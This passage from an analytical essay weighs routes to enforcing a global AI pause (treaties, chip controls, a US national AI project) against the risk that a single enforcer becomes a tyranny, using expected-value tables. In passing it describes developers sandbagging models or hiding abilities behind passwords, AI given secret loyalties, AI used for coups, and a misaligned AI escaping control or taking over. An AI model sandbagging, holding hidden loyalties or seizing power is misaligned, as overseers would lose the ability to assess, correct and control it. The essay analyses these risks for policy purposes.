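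Belfield argues that countries can't escape by stockpiling chips, because each new generation quickly makes the old one uncompetitive. That is true in a race, but less so in a pause. If everyone else has stopped, a country doesn't need to keep up with anyone and needs only enough old chips to train the forbidden model.

Controlling AI through chip supplies also leaves the United States largely unpoliced, because allies that rely on it for their defence could hardly refuse to supply its companies. The result would probably be an American-led coalition with great power over most countries, limited power over China and very little over the United States itself.

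### A lead in AI

A government might get around these limits by building AI powerful enough to let it overrule every other state. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the idea, call this the US National Project. The US government would take control of frontier development at home, perhaps by merging the leading companies, and try to hold back other countries. It would then use AI to automate AI research and try to build systems far more capable than human experts. If those systems gave it a large enough military advantage, it could forbid dangerous AI everywhere else.

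Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous AI spreads to terrorists or rogue states.
3. Fear of the project starts a war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
5. The project loses control of its AI.
6. Even superintelligence can't neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons.
7. The people in charge seize power for themselves, or can't take the steps needed to secure the world.

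Any one of these would defeat the project. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each, assuming it had avoided the earlier ones, its overall chance of success would be about 48%. At 80% each, it would be about 21%. Failure could also leave the world worse off than before the project began, because several items on the list are catastrophes.

The project would also struggle to know how far ahead it was. Chinese developers could make their models perform badly on purpose, or hide some abilities behind a password, and researchers have no general way to find the limits of what a model can do. The American officials who expected to keep their nuclear monopoly until 1956 had a similar problem.

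Forethought explains how such a project might become a world government even if nobody planned it. Someone has to decide whose instructions the first human-level AI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If that AI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a competing system. The board could give some of this power away, but other countries couldn't force it to.

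Control of AI worldwide by one power depends on AI progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and needing little help from outsiders. The January 2026 note calls its examples speculative but says nobody can rule these conditions out. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government's project would be harder to stop, but foreign powers could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until that government gave them access to the AI.

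If several governments ran the project together and controlled the whole chip supply chain, those threats would be weaker. Forethought thinks that if a world government is a serious possibility, a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country because it would be less likely to become a dictatorship. But such a coalition would also be harder for outsiders to resist.

The note suggests a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after some years. Each country's voting share would be fixed, so that none could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, partly because they might steal the AI or attack if they were frightened. Those promises would be hard to reconcile with a pause, since enforcing a pause means overruling those countries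 on AI.

### Building what the pause forbids

This route is a problem for supporters of a pause because the power that would enforce the pause must first build the AI that the pause forbids. Forethought's argument assumes that the project can align its AI. If the project can't, it will cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. But if a government can align its AI in the middle of a race, survival probably didn't depend on a pause.

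A monopoly could still be better than letting everyone build superintelligence. Suppose five developers would each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, independently of the others. The total risk would be about 67%. If the first developer would stop the other four once it succeeded, the total risk would be 20%. But if each developer had a 90% chance of killing everyone, stopping the other four would lower the risk only from almost 100% to 90%. The people most afraid of superintelligence therefore have the least to gain from a monopoly. If all five developers would make the same mistake, stopping four wouldn't help.

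Barnett and Scher consider whether the project could stop short of superintelligence, either by aiming for a single military capability or by building AI workers that gave the United States an overwhelming economic advantage. Either would carry less risk of losing control of the AI. But weaker AI would also make it harder for the United States to overrule a nuclear-armed China, and nobody knows whether any system could be strong enough for that and still be reasonably safe to build.

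They would prefer the project to recognise the danger, stop, and work on the technology for a worldwide halt. Its leaders would have to give up the power they had hoped to gain and then persuade China to stop too. The pause would then come from agreement rather than being imposed by a single power.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing for dominance. They start from two assumptions that supporters of the race make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

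To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, or rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to defeat their nuclear deterrents, and that prospect might provoke the preventive strike that Katzke and Futerman fear. Sudden progress would give researchers very little time to learn how to control a system that, by assumption, could defeat every army. Even if the project avoided both a preventive strike and a loss of control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

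Secrecy offers the United States little help. China might keep pace if its spies could steal the research, and the American lead would then disappear. China would have more reason to attack if its spies couldn't steal it.

Those who favour a lead reply that restraint is more dangerous, because a less scrupulous government may build superintelligence anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example of this reasoning, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they should build first. But the example leaves out war. If building also brought a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, slightly more than the 20% risk of holding back.

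Another reply is that the United States could use a large lead to take more time on safety. A lead that large could also provoke a war, because a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to attack.

Supporters of racing for a lead can point out that the United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme, although an attack seemed rational by the same logic. Governments don't always act as a model of rational states predicts. But the Americans held back partly because they underestimated Soviet progress. It would be odd for supporters of racing to rely on China making a similar mistake when they also assume that China understands the stakes.

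Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if AI improves gradually and confers only a modest advantage, because war and sudden loss of control would then be less likely. But in that case, no country would get far enough ahead in AI to impose a pause on the others.

### Whether any route is fast enough

Forecasts of AI progress vary a lot. The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, while researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042. These are different milestones, but the forecasts suggest that about four to 16 years remain. The table's judgements about readiness are rough.

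| Route | Evidence about timing | Ready by 2030? | Ready by 2042? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The Baruch Plan talks failed after more than three years; a weaker agency followed in 1957 and a non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970 | Very unlikely without a shock | Possible for inspections, doubtful for an authority above the great powers |
| Threat of war | The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, with few usable bombs for most of that time | Only with a new monopoly | Only with a new monopoly |
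| Chip supply | Export controls began in 2022; Belfield says his proposed institutions may take years or decades | Partly, mostly against countries without their own chip industry | Institutions perhaps, but China may no longer need foreign chips |
| A lead in AI | The enforcer appears only when the powerful AI does | Only if the AI arrives by then | Only if the AI arrives by then |

A lead in AI is the only route that would keep pace with AI however fast it developed, but for the same reason it can't prevent the first dangerous system. Control of chips is available sooner than a world authority, but it will probably constrain China less and less while governments build the institutions to use it. It may be most useful for giving governments time to negotiate. If the negotiations succeeded, though, the United States and China would probably be partners in a pause, with neither able to overrule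 the other.

A disaster could speed up an agreement. Only ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority with more power over states than any before it, but more than three years later the Soviet Union still hadn't agreed.

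## Whether a single enforcer could be trusted

An authority strong enough to stop AI research in every country could also use its power for many other purposes, and nobody outside it could stop it. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Why past tyrannies ended

A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that the worst totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended for reasons a world government could avoid. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their countries became less brutal only when new leaders chose a different course. Stalin's and Mao's regimes were most secure when their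 people were starving, so misery alone doesn't end totalitarian rule.

Caplan thinks the new leaders changed course largely because freer countries existed. Party officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its neighbours until they can overthrow it at little risk. Under a world government, officials would have no freer country to compare their own system with, and the government could let science and the economy stagnate without fearing an invasion. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that its subjects would have nowhere to emigrate to.

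Succession would remain a weak point, since even a secure dictator eventually dies. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan calls anything that helps solve this problem the great technological danger. He had in mind brain scans that expose secret doubters in the ruling party, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive. Advanced AI might solve the problem more simply, by replacing officials, who can change their minds, with systems whose goals are fixed.

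Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

These guesses cover a very long time. If the 25% were spread evenly over a thousand years of world government, an enforcer that lasted only 20 years would carry a risk of about 0.6%. The danger depends heavily on whether the enforcer gives up its power on time. But the first years may be more dangerous than later ones, because a new institution has few habits or precedents to restrain whoever captures it.

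Caplan grants that if humanity is doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he thinks people usually exaggerate such dangers. On Econlib (2008) he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, which means AI didn't. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% could accept everything he says about Stalin and Mao and still want a single enforcer.

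Bostrom, who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would have to begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If he is wrong, his 0.1% estimate for a world of many countries is too low, because one country could use AI to take over the others.

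### Decay, and competence with the wrong goal

Robin Hanson worries that a world government might deteriorate even if nobody abused it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares it to software, legal codes, firms and empires, which tend to become more tangled and harder to change as they age. Programmers eventually rewrite old software from scratch, and younger firms outgrow old ones, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions decay like this, and whether keeping them very simple would be enough to prevent it.

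Decay is slow, so it is a minor objection to a 20-year enforcer, though it could matter a lot over 50 years. An inflexible authority might not revise its technical limits as algorithms improved, or might not notice that researchers had met the conditions for lifting the pause. But decay would also weaken a tyranny. If Hanson is right, a world dictatorship might eventually collapse, whereas Caplan thinks one without rivals could stagnate and survive.

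Hanson has since come to worry more about a world government that works well. He doubts that existing forms of government could manage the whole world for long. But he has spent years promoting futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and keep its residents pleased. It might be very good at preventing rivals while its contented population shrank towards extinction. An enforcer that measured its success only by the absence of new AI could similarly keep the pause going long after the reasons for it had disappeared.

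### Fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks a world dictatorship would begin with fear of catastrophe. He describes the dictator in Christian terms as the Antichrist, a deceiver who comes to rule the world. In an interview recorded with the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he said that novels from around 1900 never properly explained why everyone submits to this ruler, but that nuclear weapons have since provided a reason. In his account, the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer people peace and safety. Thiel cites Bostrom's call for global governance as an example of this reasoning, and calls a one-world state "a power with no check".

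He applies the same warning to AI. Deseret News (2025) quotes him describing "global compute governance" as a world government that logs every keystroke, and wondering whether that would be going "from the frying pan into the fire".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, describes a later essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky as unwittingly building the treaties and regulators that a future dictator would need. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He also thinks the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

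Thiel's financial interests don't make him wrong, and frightened people do grant powers they would otherwise refuse. But they may do so whether the danger is real or imaginary, so their willingness isn't evidence about whether the danger from AI is real. Thiel fears a one-world state more than Armageddon mainly because he thinks nobody else worries about it. But the number of people who worry about a risk doesn't show how likely it is, and in this debate Bostrom, Carlsmith and MIRI's researchers all count tyranny or lock-in as a serious risk.

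A critic who advised the US government on its chip export controls thinks that whether slowing AI makes people safer depends on how governments do it. In the critic's view, whoever controlled the world's computing resources would hold enormous power, and creating such a position is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening. Strict controls might therefore do more to cause a permanent catastrophe than to prevent one.

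The critic rejects the comparison between chips and uranium that supporters of strict controls often make. Uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and an inspector can't identify the dangerous ones without looking at what people are doing. The critic spent months searching for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The inference-only chips in the hardwired pause might partly avoid this problem, because inspectors have less need to watch a chip that can't train a frontier model.

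### What the enforcer would have to do

A pause under a single power would go well only if the enforcer did four things for as long as it existed:

1. It obeys its own ban.
2. It stays trustworthy when its leaders change.
3. It doesn't extend its powers beyond what the pause needs.
4. It gives those powers up when the pause ends.

The enforcer may find it hardest to obey the ban itself. It would control the confiscated chips, know what the restricted research had found, and have a list of the people able to continue it. It could also persuade itself that it needed better AI to catch cheats. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, even a secure ruler with no rivals wants a technology that promises large gains. Two great powers would at least spy on each other, but nobody could insist on inspecting a world government's laboratories.

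Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains what a ruler could do with the forbidden systems. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that outperforms human experts could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. Developers could also give AI secret loyalties, which could pass from one generation of systems to the next and eventually into military robots. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into other systems and plan how to seize power. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when only one project is developing frontier AI, as would happen if an enforcer secretly broke its own ban.

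Forethought's scenarios all require AI far more capable than any that existed when it described them. An enforcer that obeyed its own ban would not have such AI and would still depend on people, who could refuse an order to round up its opponents. A pause that bound everyone, including the enforcer, would therefore lower the risk of tyranny as well as the risk from AI. Exempting the enforcer could raise both risks, because it could use AI to seize power, and if that AI were misaligned, it might then take over from the enforcer.

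The risk of getting a bad leader adds up over a long pause. Suppose the enforcer gets a new leader every five years, and each has a 95% chance of respecting the limits on the office. The chance that every leader does so is 81% over 20 years and 60% over 50. New leaders can also improve a bad government, as they did after Stalin and Mao. But a bad leader with enough power can prevent the next succession or choose a successor who is just as bad, so the harm from one bad leader may last much longer than the benefit of several good ones.

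The enforcer's mandate might also grow. Caplan expects that a global environmental agency with the power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment. An AI authority would face the same pressure as AI spread through the economy. It could also have legitimate reasons to ask for more power, since better algorithms would require it to monitor smaller computers and more people. The public would struggle to tell whether an expansion was necessary or just an excuse. A narrow mandate is most believable when the pause is short or research on algorithms has nearly stopped.

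Even an honest enforcer would find it hard to give up its powers. An institution that exists because of a danger has a reason to keep finding that danger. If safety research succeeded, ending the pause would mean letting other people build superintelligence just when it had become safe enough to be worth having. A ruler who had kept the ban faithfully for 20 years might decide to build it alone instead.

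### Replies to the charge of authoritarianism

MIRI's researchers answer that unrestricted development would concentrate power more than a pause would. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if AI took over most jobs, a company that won the race to develop it might collect the share of the economy that now goes to workers. The government would then merge with the company, seize it or lose power to it, and in each case ordinary people would have little say.

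Plan A tries to prevent this by spreading the technology. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with the permitted computing power could build something comparable. The planners expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the plan's ban on new open models without the duty to publish, which would concentrate power further.

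MIRI's answer works best against a race led by one government. It is weaker against people who want neither a global pause nor a national project. Barnett and Scher rate a halt and light regulation as having the same middling risk of bad lock-in. The answer could also support a world government over a race, but not over a treaty.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban won't make the world totalitarian, just as nuclear arms treaties didn't. They say their ban would also apply to governments, so no state would be allowed to build superintelligence in place of the companies. They want the ban soon because in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI research on a laptop.

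This is a good defence of an early treaty but not of a world government, because the countries that signed nuclear treaties stayed independent and kept watching one another.

Alexander's comparison of chip rules with the rules for addictive medicines has the same limit. He guesses that Plan A would move chips from roughly the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulation. That would be annoying, but he thinks people already accept more intrusive things without noticing. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security. OpenAI banned the account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Plan A, by contrast, would stop companies from keeping consumers' conversations with AI.

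These examples make it plausible that a country could regulate chips and stay free. But American regulators answer to courts and voters, and under Plan A either the United States or China can halt the chips. A world government could use the same forms and inspections and also appoint every judge who heard complaints about them.

*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008) defends world government by saying that people who warn about the risks of government should remember the risks of anarchy. Caplan's concession about a doomed humanity makes a similar comparison. Neither Hughes nor Caplan denies that a world government could become a tyranny, but for both, whether it is acceptable depends on how bad the alternative is.

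| Reply | Does it defend a narrow treaty? | Does it defend a world government? |
|---|---|---|
| A race concentrates power more | Yes | Only against a race |
| Banning one technology isn't totalitarianism | Yes, if the ban comes early | No |
| Chip rules resemble ordinary regulation | Yes | No |
| Anarchy is dangerous too | Yes | Yes, if the danger is great enough |

### Safeguards

Dividing control of the chips between two independent bodies could make a pause much safer. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of wrongly letting a dangerous project go ahead. If either can stop the project alone, it goes ahead only when both make the mistake, which happens 1% of the time. If they have to agree before stopping it, it goes ahead 19% of the time. Letting either body stop a project would also block harmless projects more often, but that mistake does much less harm. MIRI's rule that American and Chinese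 inspectors must both approve large training runs follows this principle, as do Plan A's chip switches.

The principle doesn't carry over to using force. If either body could order an attack alone, wrongful attacks would become more likely, and if both had to agree, either could protect a cheat by refusing. The two bodies also have to be independent of each other. Two departments under one ruler don't qualify, because the ruler can replace any official who refuses. The United States and China are independent, but if they share control, there is no longer a single enforcer.

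A narrow mandate could let an agency count chips and inspect data centres but deny it soldiers and advanced AI of its own. This would make it hard for the agency to become a tyranny, but also hard for it to make a great power obey, which is the reason for wanting a single enforcer. If the enforcer did have an army, keeping it within its limits would depend on people inside it who were willing to disobey illegal orders.

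Forethought suggests ways to preserve that kind of resistance when AI does some of the work. Developers would train systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts would check them for secret loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person could direct enough of it to seize power. Forethought thinks such measures could make the risk very low, though it admits a powerful leader might remove many of them. It designed the measures for democracies, where legislatures and competing companies can help enforce them. It also advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

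Time limits on emergency powers have a mixed record. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for about three centuries they gave the office back. But Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Both had armies that were personally loyal to them. An expiry date in a treaty would restrain an AI enforcer only if the enforcer's powers ended without its cooperation. For example, chips might stop accepting its commands unless many countries renewed its authority each year. Forethought's idea of a temporary arrangement that members later renegotiate needs a similar safeguard, because otherwise the enforcer might be too strong by then for anyone to bargain with.

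An expiry date could also end the pause before AI was safe. Governments could avoid this by letting the enforcer's powers lapse while each country kept its own laws against frontier training. That would work only in countries that still wanted a pause, which are the ones that least needed an enforcer.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose a pause under a single enforcer cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but adds a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, which someone judges 80% as bad as extinction. The pause removes six percentage points of extinction risk, and the tyranny costs 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. The net gain is two points before the costs of delay:

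net gain = extinction risk removed − (added chance of tyranny × its badness relative to extinction)

For someone who counts only people alive today, the deaths expected during a five-year pause could subtract nearly four points, which would turn the gain into a loss. The next table leaves out those deaths and changes one input at a time.

| What changes | Extinction risk removed | Cost of tyranny | Net gain |
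|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 points | 4 points | +2 |
| Extinction risk starts at 3%, and the pause removes the same share | 1.8 | 4 | −2.2 |
| Extinction risk starts at 50%, and the pause removes the same share | 30 | 4 | +26 |
| The pause cuts the risk only to 8% | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| The added chance of tyranny is 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 | +5.5 |
| The added chance of tyranny is 25% | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| Tyranny is half as bad as extinction | 6 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
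| Tyranny is one and a half times as bad as extinction | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The starting risk and the chance of tyranny make the most difference, because reasonable guesses about them vary widely. The 25% chance of tyranny is Caplan's figure for a single world state, and spreading it evenly over a thousand years gives the 0.6% for an enforcer that leaves after 20. The severity of tyranny matters less, because tyranny would have to be 20% worse than extinction to cancel the original gain. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but if Hanson is right about decay, a world tyranny might not last forever and should count for less.

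MIRI's point about the race can also change the answer, because only the *added* chance of tyranny counts against the pause. If the chance of permanent tyranny were 8% under a race and 5% under the enforcer, the pause would reduce both dangers, and the net gain would rise to 8.4 points.

So far the comparison has been between a single enforcer and no pause, but Step 3 also requires the enforcer to do better than a treaty. Suppose a treaty between the great powers adds only a 1% chance of tyranny. The single enforcer's extra four percentage points are as bad as 3.2 points of extinction risk, so it has to remove at least 3.2 points more extinction risk than the treaty does. In the earlier illustration with invented yearly risks, a pause policed by two great powers had a 32% chance of lasting 20 years, and one policed by a hegemon had a 47% chance. If the benefits are proportional to those chances,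 the treaty removes about 4.1 points of extinction risk and the hegemon removes six. The treaty then has the larger net gain, 3.3 points compared with two.

The hegemon is a better choice than the treaty only if the extinction risk starts above about 17%. People who think AI will probably kill everyone could therefore reasonably prefer a single enforcer, while someone who shares the median researcher's estimate of 10% should prefer the treaty. But if the hegemon had a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the treaty would be better however high the extinction risk.
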